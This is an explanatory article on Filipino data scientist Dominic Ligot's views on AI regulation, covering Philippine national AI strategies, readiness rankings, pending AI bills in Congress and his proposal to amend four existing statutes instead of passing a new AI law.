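# Dominic Ligot's views on AI regulation and national AI strategy in the Philippines

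## Who Dominic Ligot is and how Philippine AI policy is made

Dominic "Doc" Ligot is a Filipino data scientist and entrepreneur who writes and advises on how the Philippines should govern artificial intelligence (AI). He wants the state to set rules for AI but fears it will overregulate, and he would rather Congress amend existing laws than write a separate AI code. Congress has not yet passed a general AI law, but about 40 House bills and 7 Senate bills on AI were pending in June 2026, according to Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026). Four government departments and a privacy regulator each handle part of AI policy.

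### Career and business

Ligot started in banking, in risk analytics, which uses data to estimate losses such as unpaid loans. He described his move out of finance in Ligot (2025), *Doc Ligot on AI, Impact, and Why the Philippines Needs 1 Million AI Workers*, an interview that the business site Financial Adviser PH ran under his own byline. By his account, he was tracking social media reports in real time during one typhoon season and came to see them as calls for help. That led him to found CirroLytix, a company meant to put data scientists to work on health, human rights and disinformation.

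Its best-known project is AEDES, a platform for predicting outbreaks of dengue, a mosquito-borne disease, from internet search trends, climate data and satellite imagery. The idea came out of a hackathon. AEDES was a global winner at NASA's Space Apps competition in 2019, according to Data and AI Ethics PH's *About us* page, and later gained recognition as a "digital public good". Ligot also helped lead Project SPARTA, a national programme that trained more than 40,000 professionals in data skills.

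He started Data and AI Ethics PH in 2019 because, he said in the interview, adoption was moving fast and few people were discussing fairness, bias, consent or accountability. It is now a non-profit in Pasig, Metro Manila, with Carl Javier as executive director. The interviewer credited Ligot with training "everyone from students to senators", though neither of them named the senators or described the courses.

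Ligot has a commercial interest in how widely Filipinos use AI. Global CIO Forum's speaker biography, *Dominic Vincent Ligot*, describes CirroLytix as an "AI training and consulting company" and lists him as chair of AI ethics and safety at the Philippine AI Business Association. His columns at Financial Adviser PH close with an invitation to contact him for guidance or training. His goal of one million AI-enabled Filipinos would enlarge the market for what he sells, and strict rules that slowed adoption could shrink it. Regulation could also bring him business, since companies facing new rules pay for advice on how to comply. The non-profit is not fully separate from the business, because its team includes CirroLytix's chief executive, Claire San Juan-Tayco. These interests don't make his arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check his claims about the cost of regulation against other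 evidence.

### The International AI Safety Report

Ligot's main international role was on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Governments backed the review after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Ligot on the panel as "Philippines: Dominic Vincent Ligot, CirroLytix". He was already on the panel for the interim edition of May 2024, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024).

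Thirty governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated the panel's members. SAMENA Trends (2025), a telecommunications magazine, names Ligot as the nominee of the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT). It says the Philippine contribution focused on labour market risks, the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, and fake content. The article also praises Ligot's part in the discussions, but it cites the website of Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, then a DICT undersecretary, as its source, so the praise probably comes from the department that nominated him.

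The role is evidence that his government trusted him on AI risk, but it doesn't make his views on legislation more authoritative. The 2025 edition had 96 contributors, and the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content and recommended no specific policies. The panel gave "technical feedback only" on the next edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

It is doubtful that Ligot still holds the seat. The British government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report*, updated on 4 July 2025, has "Awaiting nomination" for the Philippines, though Data and AI Ethics PH still presents him as the country's representative. The 2026 edition lists the Philippines as a nominating country but leaves the members' names to a separate web page. The contributor lists for the 2024 and 2025 editions confirm that he was a member for those editions.

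### His public record on regulation

Ligot's policy writing is mostly short opinion columns for business readers, not research papers or formal submissions to Congress. The earliest relevant document is a group statement that takes a different position from the columns. In May 2023 the Ambit Coalition, a civic group working on AI governance in developing countries, addressed its *Public Call on Ethics, Safety, and Governance of AI in the Philippines* (2023) to Congress and two departments. It lists Ligot as a founding member of the group's Philippine council and Data Ethics PH as a supporting organisation.

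Legislators had by then proposed amending the Intellectual Property Code, the Revised Penal Code and the Cybercrime Prevention Act to deal with AI. The coalition called such measures "piecemeal" and welcomed two comprehensive bills instead. It concluded that the privacy, cybercrime and intellectual property laws were "not enough" to protect Filipinos, and asked for new laws on algorithms and generative AI.

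By December 2025 Ligot was recommending something close to the approach the coalition had criticised. In Ligot (2025), *Stop Writing New AI Laws. Amend the Old Ones*, he argued for updating four existing statutes rather than passing an omnibus AI law, a single new statute covering all sectors. Both texts describe the old laws as inadequate as they stand, but they propose different remedies. This does not prove that Ligot changed his mind, because a coalition statement is weaker evidence of one member's opinion than a signed column. His column does not mention the coalition's earlier call.

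Between the two, when the safety report appeared, Jocelle Batapa-Sigue (2025) published remarks by Ligot. He told her that AI's speed of change calls for "a soft and domain-specific approach to regulation". Soft regulation relies on guidelines and voluntary standards, while hard regulation imposes binding duties with penalties. A domain-specific rule applies to one field, such as banking or medicine, while a horizontal rule applies to every industry. Ligot acknowledged the appeal of hard, horizontal rules and said the difficulty was "finding the right equilibrium". His later proposal only partly fits this preference, because amendments to a statute are hard law and the Data Privacy Act already applies across industries.

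In the same remarks, he said that teams drafting AI policy should take account of "positionality", the way members' own backgrounds shape their judgement, or they risk writing existing inequalities into the rules. He also thought that policymakers and scientists often talk past each other because policymakers reason from principles and scientists from data and experiments.

In the August 2025 interview, Ligot named two things that keep him up at night: people misusing AI, and government regulating it so heavily that innovation dies. A month later, in Ligot (2025), *The Philippines at an AI Crossroads*, he acknowledged that thoughtful rules could raise investor confidence. In Ligot (2026), *Behind the Scenes of AI Regulation*, he wrote, "We are trying to build AI rules that protect Filipinos." He described long meetings and careful reading but named no bill, agency or committee, so the column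 does not show which rules he helped draft.

### The departments and the privacy regulator

In 2021, the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) issued the National AI Strategy Roadmap (NAISR), a plan for developing an AI industry, and a second edition followed in 2024, according to Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance*. The DTI also set up the Center for AI Research, a national research hub. The Department of Science and Technology (DOST) later proposed a separate plan, the National AI Strategy for the Philippines (NAIS-PH), which President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. approved in 2025.

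The DICT is responsible for digital infrastructure and cybersecurity, and has argued that it should oversee AI governance instead of several agencies. Batapa-Sigue later wrote that during her time there, the department filed formal positions on AI bills and asserted its role as lead agency.

The fourth department is the Department of Economy, Planning and Development (DEPDev), which coordinates plans across government. Under its former name, the National Economic and Development Authority (NEDA), it issued the *Policy Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By mid-2026 it was consulting on a national AI governance framework, which Undersecretary Rosemarie Edillon expected to be final within two months, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer article *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout* (2026).

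Unlike those four, the National Privacy Commission enforces a law that already covers AI, the Data Privacy Act. In 2024 it issued an advisory on how the act applies to AI systems that process personal data. Organisations must also register automated data processing systems with the commission, as the law firm SyCipLaw explains in an overview for Conventus Law.

Officials have tried to coordinate these efforts. In March 2025 the National Innovation Council, which spans several departments, approved an AI committee with members from government and the private sector. But in June 2026 another Inquirer article, *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, still described the work as scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates. Marcos then created a National Artificial Intelligence Council by executive order (Newsbytes.PH, *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH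 policy*, 2026).

A roadmap or strategy guides government spending and programmes, and an executive order directs the executive branch. Creating new crimes or new rights against private companies generally takes an act of Congress. In January 2026, two House members from Camarines Sur urged Congress to back the president's strategy with legislation (Manila Bulletin, *Bill of rights law needed as Philippines moves deeper into AI sphere*, 2026).

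### How a bill moves through Congress

A member of the House files a bill, which receives a number and goes to a committee after a first reading of its title. Most AI bills have gone to the committee on information and communications technology. When many bills address the same subject, the committee can form a technical working group, in which legislators' staff, agency officials and invited experts compare the texts and draft one version. If the committee approves this substitute bill, the full House considers it in place of the originals. Members debate and amend it on second reading and vote on the final text on third reading.

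The Senate passes its own version, and a conference committee of both chambers settles the differences. The president can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law by taking no action for 30 days.

A working group in the Philippine House of Representatives is now combining many separate proposals into a substitute bill called the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act. Some of the proposals overlap heavily. For example, *House Bill No. 13* and House Bill No. 5158 share that short title, and each would create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence. Pia Cayetano has filed a separate bill in the Senate, as reported in ABS-CBN's *Pia Cayetano files bill to regulate AI, create 'National AI Commission'*.

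Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends. The 20th Congress opened in July 2025, so members had to refile the bills from 2023 to revive them. House Bill No. 13 has almost the same long title as House Bill No. 7913, one of the two comprehensive bills that the Ambit Coalition welcomed in 2023.

Once a committee has put its effort into a single substitute bill, it is easiest to pass a single law. Ligot's proposal to amend four statutes would need either several bills, some probably before other committees, or one bill that changes all four.

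### The four existing statutes

These are the laws that Ligot wants Congress to update:

- **Data Privacy Act of 2012:** how organisations collect, use and protect personal data, including in automated processing.
- **Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012:** offences such as illegal access, computer fraud, identity theft and online libel, with powers to collect electronic evidence, as Tupaz (2026), in *Philippines AI Note*, sets out.
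- **Intellectual Property Code:** copyright, patents, trademarks and unfair competition.
- **Labor Code:** hiring, working conditions, dismissal and labour relations.

### Timeline, 2021 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | DTI issues the first NAISR |
| March and May 2023 | House members file House Bills No. 7396 and No. 7913 |
| May 2023 | Ambit Coalition publishes its call on AI governance |
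| May 2024 | Interim international safety report appears |
| 2024 | DTI launches NAISR 2.0; National Privacy Commission issues its AI advisory |
| January 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report appears |
| February 2025 | NEDA issues its policy note on AI |
| March 2025 | National Innovation Council approves an AI committee |
| 2025 | Marcos approves NAIS-PH |
| July 2025 | 20th Congress opens; Cayetano files a Senate AI bill |
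| December 2025 | Ligot publishes his column against new AI laws |
| June 2026 | DEPDev announces that its governance framework is near completion |
| November 2026 | Newsbytes.PH reports the signing of Executive Order No. 131 |
| December 2026 | The House substitute bill remains pending |

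## The national AI strategy: weak readiness, eager users and the risk of overregulation

Since 2025 the Philippines has had two overlapping national AI plans, the DTI's roadmap and the DOST's strategy. Both make the government responsible for building up skills, computing power and research. Ligot also thinks the country is short of these, but he believes ordinary Filipinos are ahead of the state in using AI and that strict rules could hold them back.

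### From NAISR to NAIS-PH

The DTI launched the first NAISR on 5 May 2021. According to a DTI (2021) staff newsletter, its framework has two pillars, seven "strategic imperatives" and four dimensions: digitisation and infrastructure, research and development, workforce development, and regulation. In its launch speech, the DTI said it wanted the country to become an "AI Center of Excellence" that sells data processing and AI services to the world, as its next big earner after outsourcing. The speech, which had only one sentence on regulation, cited an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that AI could add 12%, or US$92 billion, to Philippine GDP by 2030.

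The roadmap's main institution was to be a national research centre, led by the private sector and staffed by full-time scientists, which companies could consult instead of setting up their own laboratories. The DTI launched it as the Center for AI Research on 3 July 2024, three years after the roadmap, together with NAISR 2.0 and with support from the Asian Development Bank (DTI, 2024). According to an advance notice from the DTI (2024), the new edition covers generative AI and gives more attention to ethics and governance. Arsenio Balisacan, then head of the economic planning agency, welcomed it but said the country also had to retrain displaced workers and pass a bill on cheaper internet access (NEDA, 2024).

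The DOST had been planning separately and already had an AI roadmap for 2022 to 2028, which Ipac lists among earlier policy initiatives in *Artificial intelligence and the law in the Philippines*. In April 2025 its secretary, Renato Solidum Jr., proposed NAIS-PH, with five strategies running to 2028: infrastructure, workforce, innovation, ethics and policy, and deployment. The DOST (2025) promised a 26-fold increase in high-performance computing by 2028 and a national computing centre. Its regional offices would help small firms find AI tools. Marcos later approved the strategy at a meeting, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *PBBM* release.

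NAIS-PH covers many of the same areas as NAISR but involves more agencies and emphasizes public research and computing more. It does not seem to have replaced the older plan. The DOST's account of Solidum's speech lists the DTI among eight institutions leading the work and does not mention the DTI's roadmap. A year later, in April 2026, the Philippine contact point added *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0* (2026) to the OECD's database of AI policies, so the government still treated the roadmap as current.

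Ligot appears not to have publicly assessed NAISR, NAISR 2.0 or NAIS-PH by name. The closest he has come is a promise his two organisations made in February 2026 to send recommendations to the agencies driving the national strategy. He and the two departments identify similar problems with skills and infrastructure, and he shares the DTI's optimism about jobs. He differs from the DTI on regulation, which the department presented as a protection for human rights and he often presents as a threat to growth.

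### The readiness and adoption figures

In his September 2025 column, Ligot contrasted the Philippines' poor rankings for national AI readiness with its high rankings for individual use. He had used the same figures in GMA News' *The Philippines and AI*, which appears to date from 2024. At the time he was also head of AI and research at the trade association of the outsourcing industry, a large employer with a stake in AI policy.

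| Producer | Philippine result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes Institute | 82nd of 124 countries; zero for digital skills | Preparedness for AI |
| Oxford Insights | 65th of 193 | Government readiness to use AI in public services |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn | 86%, against 75% globally | Share of knowledge workers who use AI |
| Electronics Hub | 1st | Monthly searches for AI tools per 100,000 people |
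| Writerbuddy | 4th | Web traffic to AI sites |

The Descartes ranking is the hardest to interpret because neither column gives its year or method. Many indices assign zero to the lowest-scoring country, so the Philippines' zero for digital skills may mean that it came last, not that Filipinos have none.

The Oxford Insights rank was out of date when Ligot published it in September 2025. It comes from the 2023 index, as *Buzzword Board* shows, a paper from the government's think tank, the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS). The country had dropped from 54th of 181 in 2022, according to BusinessWorld's *How the Philippines compares in government AI readiness*. PIDS attributes the drop to lower scores for infrastructure, human capital and how well data represents the population. The country still got full marks for having a national vision and a data protection law.

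It has since recovered. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported a rank of 49th out of 195, which implies 56th the year before. Oxford Insights changed its method for the 2025 edition, so some of the rise may not reflect real improvement. The gap between plans and the ability to carry them out remained, with the Philippines scoring 84.50 out of 100 for policy capacity but 48.11 for AI infrastructure and 42.46 for development and diffusion.

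Ligot told Cruz that the country was "strong in policy capacity and governance, but weak everywhere else", and that its biggest weaknesses were infrastructure and public sector adoption. He was right about infrastructure, but public sector adoption scored 69.17, almost as high as governance at 70.84. Development and diffusion scored lowest, which fits his wider worry that Filipinos use AI without producing much of it.

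The adoption figures need similar care. Microsoft sells AI tools to offices and owns LinkedIn, so it has an interest in reporting widespread use. The 86% covers only knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information, so it leaves out farmers, drivers and most shop staff. Search volume measures curiosity, and web traffic counts visits, not people.

The World Bank has better evidence of heavy use. *The Philippines AI Imperative* (2026), on Jocelle Batapa-Sigue's website, cites a 2025 World Bank report that puts the Philippines among middle-income countries with unusually high use of generative AI for the size of their economies. The bank also found that use per internet user was still low in most developing countries.

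Only 14.9% of Philippine firms use AI tools, and most of those are large companies in cities, according to PIDS's *PH businesses lag in AI adoption despite digital access*. This is compatible with the much higher 86% figure because employees can use chatbots at work without their companies adopting any AI tools. The PIDS figure therefore gives some support to Ligot's conclusion that adoption in the Philippines is "bottom-up rather than top-down", with individuals learning outside the classroom. However, it counts against his claim that startups and small firms are driving much of the enthusiasm.

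Rankings of the Philippines' AI readiness differ so widely that officials can find one to support almost any argument. The country placed 11th of 38 in one index, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines ranks 11th most AI-ready country globally* (2025), but that index measures attitudes and habits such as trust, comfort and frequency of use. The consultancy Capital Economics, which assesses how well economies can develop AI and spread its use, ranked the country close to last, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines ranks near bottom globally in AI readiness* (2026).

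In October 2026 the DICT secretary, Henry Aguda, said the Philippines was first or second in Southeast Asia in areas such as AI policy and skills. According to Newsbytes.PH's *Ex-DICT asec. questions Aguda's claim on PH AI ranking in Asean* (2026), a former DICT official, Allan Cabanlong, asked him to name the study behind the claim. In the 2025 Oxford Insights index, Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia all ranked above the Philippines overall.

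### One million AI-enabled Filipinos

Ligot's remedy is to widen access. In the August 2025 interview, he said the country had the talent but needed tools, training and infrastructure. He wants one million Filipinos, in the provinces as well as Manila, to be able to "build, use, or understand AI". He connects this to "data poverty", his term for when people cannot get or use data that could change their lives. He sees this as a matter of fairness as well as internet speed.

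The target of one million is about 25 times the number of people that Project SPARTA trained. But Ligot's definition counts anyone who uses AI, so the country may have already passed the target. Outsourcing alone employs more than 1.6 million people, according to *AI and Philippines' economic strategic directions*, a BusinessWorld essay by the economist Cesar Polvorosa Jr. If 86% of them use AI, there are nearly 1.4 million users in that industry. The target would be more demanding if it counted only people who can build AI systems or apply them to a particular job. Ligot did not set such a requirement or a deadline in the interview.

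The DOST plans to use SPARTA for training too, but Solidum wants trainees to have a plan for using AI at work before they enrol, which he hopes will raise completion rates.

Training also does little for people without a good connection. Reynaldo Lugtu Jr., who runs a digital consultancy, told Cruz that in remote provinces and among small businesses AI exists "in press releases and pilot projects more than in daily life". He called for better rural connectivity and AI that works in local languages. In the same article, Ligot asked for more data centres and a faster AI code of conduct, so his proposals go beyond training.

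### AI in government systems

On 31 March 2026 Ligot published a column titled "eGov: AI Before Interoperability". Interoperability is the ability of separate computer systems to exchange data, for example when a city hall checks an applicant's identity against the national ID database. The title suggests concern that government is adding AI before its systems can exchange data, but the title alone is not enough to attribute that argument to him.

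The concern would have been reasonable. Only a week earlier, the DICT had signed the rules that implement the E-Governance Act and require agencies to adopt common technical standards, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT signs IRR of E-Governance Act to push interoperable digital services* (2026). De Leon's *Philippines lags behind SEA peers in digital government readiness* reports that the Philippines scored 0.28 out of 1 in the OECD's latest index of digital government, third from the bottom among eight countries and below the Southeast Asian average of 0.37. The OECD collected that data before the new rules existed.

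Money was also short. In April 2026 a surge of users crashed eGovPH, the government's main services app, for nearly five hours one day and six the next. The DICT then took 12 government systems offline because it could not pay for enough cloud server space, according to *DICT shuts down 12 govt digital systems* (2026), a Philstar.com report on a Senate hearing. The app's AI assistant ran on the same cloud service as the national ID and a platform for around 1,000 local governments, so a surge in use of one could affect the others.

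Ligot supports the use of AI in government. BitPinas' *AI Over Blockchain* reports that he has urged officials to use AI rather than blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, to make government more transparent.

### Would strict rules leave the country a consumer of AI?

Ligot built his argument about regulation and innovation over two columns. In September 2025 he wrote that standards as strict as the European Union's could raise compliance costs and slow adoption, especially for startups and small firms. Ligot (2025), in *The AI Crossroads*, went further in October. He warned that "sweeping, draconian rules" could make Filipinos "AI consumers rather than producers" and set the country back permanently. Taken together, the columns argue as follows:

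1. The Philippines adopts strict AI rules that apply across the economy.
2. Compliance costs rise, and startups and small firms feel them most.
3. These firms adopt less AI and develop fewer products of their own.
4. The country goes on buying AI from abroad and cannot catch up.

The Philippines had not adopted strict AI rules by early December 2026. The main decision since the October column was Executive Order No. 131, which created the AI council and adopted a national governance framework, according to Newsbytes.PH. The risk of overregulation that Ligot describes now depends mainly on the bills still in Congress.

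Ligot is probably right that compliance is a bigger burden for small firms. Legal advice and documentation can cost a company with ten employees almost as much as one with a thousand, and the smaller company has fewer sales to cover the bill. Congress could reduce that burden by exempting small firms or regulating only high-risk uses. Ligot gives no estimate of the cost and no example of a Filipino startup that rules have harmed. When his interviewer asked in August 2025 what kept small firms from using AI, he answered "Fear. And myths", such as the belief that it costs millions, and did not mention regulation.

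The move from using AI to producing it is harder to defend. A law firm that subscribes to an American chatbot is a consumer of AI, and lighter rules might just lead to more subscriptions. The Philippines has no general AI law, yet it is already mostly a consumer. Ligot made this point himself in February 2026, at a policy forum that his organisations held with support from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. "We are fast adopters but slow builders," he said, as quoted in Manila Bulletin's *A roadmap to transform the country* (2026).

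The explanations at the forum had little to do with regulation. Frances Claire Tayco, the chief executive of CirroLytix, said that much university research "ends up in pilot graveyards" and asked how to build enough structure to keep such projects going. CirroLytix's *Grassroots Perspectives on AI*, based on a round table of 20 experts in September 2025, lists infrastructure gaps, fragmented mandates and dependence on foreign technology. Ligot also co-wrote an essay, "The Case for Sovereign AI", for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The Solutions Review* (2025). Sovereign AI means systems that a country builds and controls itself. Building them requires computing power and investment as well as permissive rules.

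The bank Citi sees similar obstacles. It expects competition for capital, high borrowing costs and uncertain project timelines to limit the country's gains from the AI boom, according to *PH must address infrastructure gaps to tap AI boom, says Citi* (Quiambao, 2026). This can also support Ligot's case against overregulation, because a startup that already struggles to borrow has less money for lawyers, so regulation could make an existing weakness worse.

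The word "permanently" goes beyond Ligot's evidence. Congress can amend a law that turns out to be too strict. A delay could still do lasting harm if engineers and investors settle in other countries, but he names no country where that has happened because of AI rules.

On 9 October 2025 Ligot wrote that regulatory choices over the next 12 to 18 months would decide whether the Philippines became a hub for AI industries or a bystander. That period ends between October 2026 and April 2027. The executive order fell within it, and a law still could if Congress acts quickly. The forecast will be difficult to check when the period ends, because it would take years to see whether the country had become a hub. In August 2026 the technology entrepreneur Joey Gurango expected a critical point for AI adoption, rather than regulation, within two to four years, according to Newsbytes.PH's *In AI, Pinoy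 tech pioneer sees biggest technology shift yet* (2026).

### Critics of the strategy

Other critics worry more about whether the government can carry out its plans. In his BusinessWorld essay, Polvorosa describes NAISR 2.0 as incomplete rather than misguided, strong in vision but "short in operational detail". He writes that it recognises the need to develop talent but does not specify enough investment to meet it. It proposes a national computing network in a country where electricity costs are among the highest in Asia and public spending on research is below 0.4% of GDP. He also thinks it treats AI too much as a technology and does not connect it to policy on exports or farming. No single authority coordinates the budgets and standards of the agencies involved.

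Private companies have supplied some of the missing infrastructure. Manila Bulletin's *Why the Philippines should build its own AI infrastructure* (2025) lists a data centre of up to 50 megawatts built by the telecoms company PLDT and facilities from Amazon and Equinix, but finds no coherent plan to link them. The DOST plans to spend 2.6 billion pesos on AI projects through 2028, a modest sum for a strategy that covers everything from farming to national security.

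These criticisms fit Ligot's account of weak readiness, but they make regulation look like a smaller obstacle than he suggests. PIDS found that most firms already have computers and internet access, and Polvorosa concludes from its survey that organisation, finance and skills are what hold them back. Keeping regulation light could leave all three problems unsolved.

Jose Miguelito Enriquez worries about too little regulation. Writing for Fulcrum in April 2025, he argued that the government had focused far more on enabling AI than on making sure people develop and use it responsibly. The second roadmap's added material on ethics had not corrected this imbalance, because a roadmap does not bind companies.

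Ligot came closer to this view at the February 2026 forum. He said that without safer AI, the country would get "shadow AI", unregulated experimentation that puts citizens at risk. The forum's recommendations included sector-specific codes of ethics and ways for citizens to seek redress. Participants preferred executive orders and technical standards to a new "mega law", though the Manila Bulletin article reads like the organisers' press release, so its claim of a consensus on this preference should be treated with some caution. Codes and standards can guide companies that want to behave well, but a citizen harmed by a company that does not would usually need a law to rely on.

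## The AI bills in Congress: his case for amending existing laws

The House working group is merging 26 of the AI bills filed in the 20th Congress into one, but Ligot would rather Congress amend four existing laws. His amendments and the merged bill would create many of the same rights, including the right to an explanation and human review when software refuses someone a loan. The main difference is that the merged bill would also make companies register and check high-risk systems.

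### The bills and the substitute text

Some of the bills are complete codes. Representative Raymond Adrian Salceda's National Artificial Intelligence Code, proposed in the House of Representatives' *HB-00057* (2025), has separate rules for finance, healthcare, schools, policing and other fields. Other bills list general rights. Ferrer and Tupaz (2026) point out in *From principles to practice* that House Bills 2827 and 3195 contain the same five, including a right to know and freedom from algorithmic discrimination. Narrower bills deal with a single harm. According to Menon's *Regulating Risk*, Senate Bill 758 would make platforms remove harmful deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) within 24 hours of a verified complaint.

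Senate Bill 1714 covers many of the same subjects as Senate Bill 758, and House Bill 7627 has the same title as Salceda's code. Merging the House bills should remove some of the duplication, but the merger doesn't include the Senate's bills.

Representative Javier Miguel Benitez chairs the technical working group. His substitute bill combines 26 bills, three resolutions and a speech, according to The Manila Times (2026). "We should not stifle innovation, but we regulate the risk," he told a business summit in June. *Shaping the Blueprint* (Florano, Marfil and colleagues, 2026), a University of the Philippines policy brief, gives the most detailed account of the bill's text and compares it with the results of a public forum.

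The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. It presumes that systems used in employment, financial services, education, healthcare, elections and several other fields are high-risk. Operators would have to register these systems and show, through a conformity assessment, that they meet the legal requirements. Limited-risk systems would need only a light notification, and minimal-risk systems would be exempt. Penalties include fines of ₱100,000 to ₱10 million and prison terms of six months to twelve years. Companies that can document that they followed recognised standards would get some protection.

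The July draft also included a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where startups could develop and test new systems. Under the draft, employers could not dismiss anyone based solely on an algorithm's decision, and they would have to give workers 60 days' notice and retraining before AI displaced them. *A civil society map of AI risks in the Philippines* (2026) takes these details from *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026), a contributed article on Philstar.com. According to that article, more of the bill's provisions promote AI than restrict it, for example by funding computing access for Filipino researchers. The article seems favourable to the bill, so this claim needs checking against the final text.

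Benitez had hoped that the House would pass an AI law by July 2026 and that the president would sign it by January 2027, according to the Visayan Daily Star. The House missed the July date. The working group held only its second meeting on the bill on 13 July, according to UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives*, and was still consolidating the text on 30 October.

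No committee approval had been reported by early December. The bill now looks very unlikely to be signed in January, because the full House and the Senate would both have to act first. But the 20th Congress runs until mid-2028, so there is still time to pass it.

### Ligot's amendments, statute by statute

Ligot published his alternative on 9 December 2025, six days after a House hearing on AI. There were 21 AI bills by then, according to Cuisia (2025), an invited observer who criticised their vague definitions and the power they would give the state. Ligot instead argued that AI mostly worsens problems that existing laws address, so Congress should update those laws rather than create a "parallel legal universe".

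For the **Data Privacy Act**, he proposes three changes:

- a definition of automated decision-making that fits AI;
- a right to explanation for people affected by algorithmic decisions;
- mandatory human intervention in high-stakes cases, such as credit scoring and job applications.

The National Privacy Commission has already issued guidance on AI, and Ligot wants Congress to turn it into enforceable rights and duties. This is probably his most practical proposal, because the law, the regulator and the complaints process already exist. But amendments can stall too. A House committee approved changes to the Data Privacy Act in February 2021, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House bill amending Data Privacy Act hurdles first reading*, and almost five years later Ligot was still asking Congress to modernise it.

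He would expand the **Cybercrime Prevention Act** to explicitly cover "AI-generated content and malicious autonomous systems". He regards deepfakes, AI-driven phishing and automated hacking as new ways to commit old crimes, such as fraud, identity theft and unauthorised access. With explicit wording, investigators would not have to ask whether a case falls within their jurisdiction.

Amending existing laws works well for phishing, which is fraud whether a person or a program writes the message. It works less well for sexual deepfakes, which may not involve stolen money or a break-in. Menon describes how the actress Angel Aquino asked senators for stricter laws after someone circulated pornographic deepfakes of her. "AI-generated content" is also too broad to be an offence by itself, since it includes advertisements and jokes, so Congress would still have to decide which content to punish.

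His amendments to the **Intellectual Property Code** would:

- recognise AI-assisted works and define who owns them;
- clarify authorship and inventorship when human and AI contributions overlap;
- provide "partial or hybrid protection" for works that machines largely generate.

He does not say how long hybrid protection would last or how much work a human author would have to contribute. Still, the case for amendment is strong here, because the code already determines who counts as an author or inventor. The policy brief's account of the substitute bill does not cover copyright or patents, so Congress may need to amend the code even if it passes the bill.

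Ligot thinks the **Labor Code** may face the most urgent challenge. He would require transparency in AI-driven workforce decisions and human review of hiring and firing recommendations. He would also protect workers from invasive algorithmic surveillance and require employers who automate jobs to retrain workers. The retraining duty could be expensive and resembles the one in the substitute bill, so his preference for amending existing laws doesn't always mean lighter regulation.

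### The cybercrime law as a precedent

Ligot's main historical argument is that Congress made this mistake with the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012. He describes it as an attempt to cover "every possible online offense in one go", which produced overlaps, ambiguities and an online libel provision that people have used against journalists and critics. In 2020 a Manila court convicted Maria Ressa, who runs the news site Rappler, of online libel.

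The precedent only partly supports him. The act took the existing crime of libel from the Revised Penal Code, applied it to computer systems and raised the penalty by one degree. The provision Ligot criticises extended an old offence to a new technology, much as he now proposes for AI. A badly written amendment could have done the same damage as a new law.

This could happen again under one of the pending bills, House Bill 3905, which would raise the penalty by one degree when someone uses AI to commit or enhance a crime. Menon welcomes the bill as protection against online abuse and includes defamation among the crimes it could affect. If it does cover defamation, a critic who used a chatbot to help write a libellous post could face a heavier sentence than one who wrote it alone.

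Ligot predicts three harms from new AI laws: fragmentation, where overlapping statutes confuse courts and regulators; redundancy, where new provisions duplicate old ones; and loopholes, which appear when lawmakers fail to make the laws fit together.

The substitute bill supports his point about redundancy. It would create a separate offence of using AI to commit, facilitate or conceal fraud and other crimes, punishable by six to twelve years in prison, although fraud is already a crime. At the university forum, only 4 of 30 respondents wanted to bring AI-assisted crime under the cybercrime law, an approach close to Ligot's. Another 12 preferred combining a separate offence with heavier penalties for existing ones.

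His prediction of fragmentation is less certain. One law could give courts a single set of definitions, while amending four laws could produce four different sets. The substitute bill does not settle whether cities and provinces may pass their own AI ordinances, but Ligot's amendments don't address that either. Both approaches could leave loopholes, since a new law may fit badly with old ones and amendments leave out whatever the old laws never covered.

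### A refused loan under both approaches

Suppose a Filipino applies for a loan through an app. The lender sends her data to a scoring model developed by a company in Shanghai, and her application is rejected within seconds.

Today she would rely mainly on the Data Privacy Act. She can ask the lender for information about automated processing if it was the sole basis for a decision that significantly affects her. She can also correct wrong data and complain to the National Privacy Commission. The lender remains responsible for personal data it sends abroad for processing, so it can't just refer her to the data processor in Shanghai. But the act does not clearly entitle her to the reasons for her score or to a new decision by a person.

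Other guidance adds little that she could enforce. The privacy commission's advisory covers transparency and fairness in AI. The central bank has issued AI principles for the institutions it supervises, but a guide by the law firm MoFo describes them as nonbinding. The Securities and Exchange Commission, not the central bank, generally supervises lending companies that are not banks.

| What she could demand | Today | Ligot's amendments | Substitute bill |
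|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an automated decision | Some information on request | Not specified | Yes |
| Explanation | General information about the processing | Yes, but he does not define its contents | Yes, in terms a layperson can understand |
| Human review | No clear right | Yes | Yes |
| Way to challenge the result | Correct data or complain to the privacy commission | Human intervention; no separate appeal specified | Right to contest the decision and seek a remedy |
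| AI-specific checks on the model | None | None proposed | Registration and conformity assessment |

Ligot's amendments would give her most of what she needs after the refusal. Neither approach would entitle her to the loan, since a human reviewer could look at her income and refuse her again.

The larger difference is that a conformity assessment could force the lender to get technical information from the developer before using the model. Without that information, a lender that buys scores from abroad may not understand why the model rejected an applicant, and a right to an explanation does little for the applicant if nobody in the Philippines can give one. Congress could add a similar duty to the Data Privacy Act, but Ligot did not propose one.

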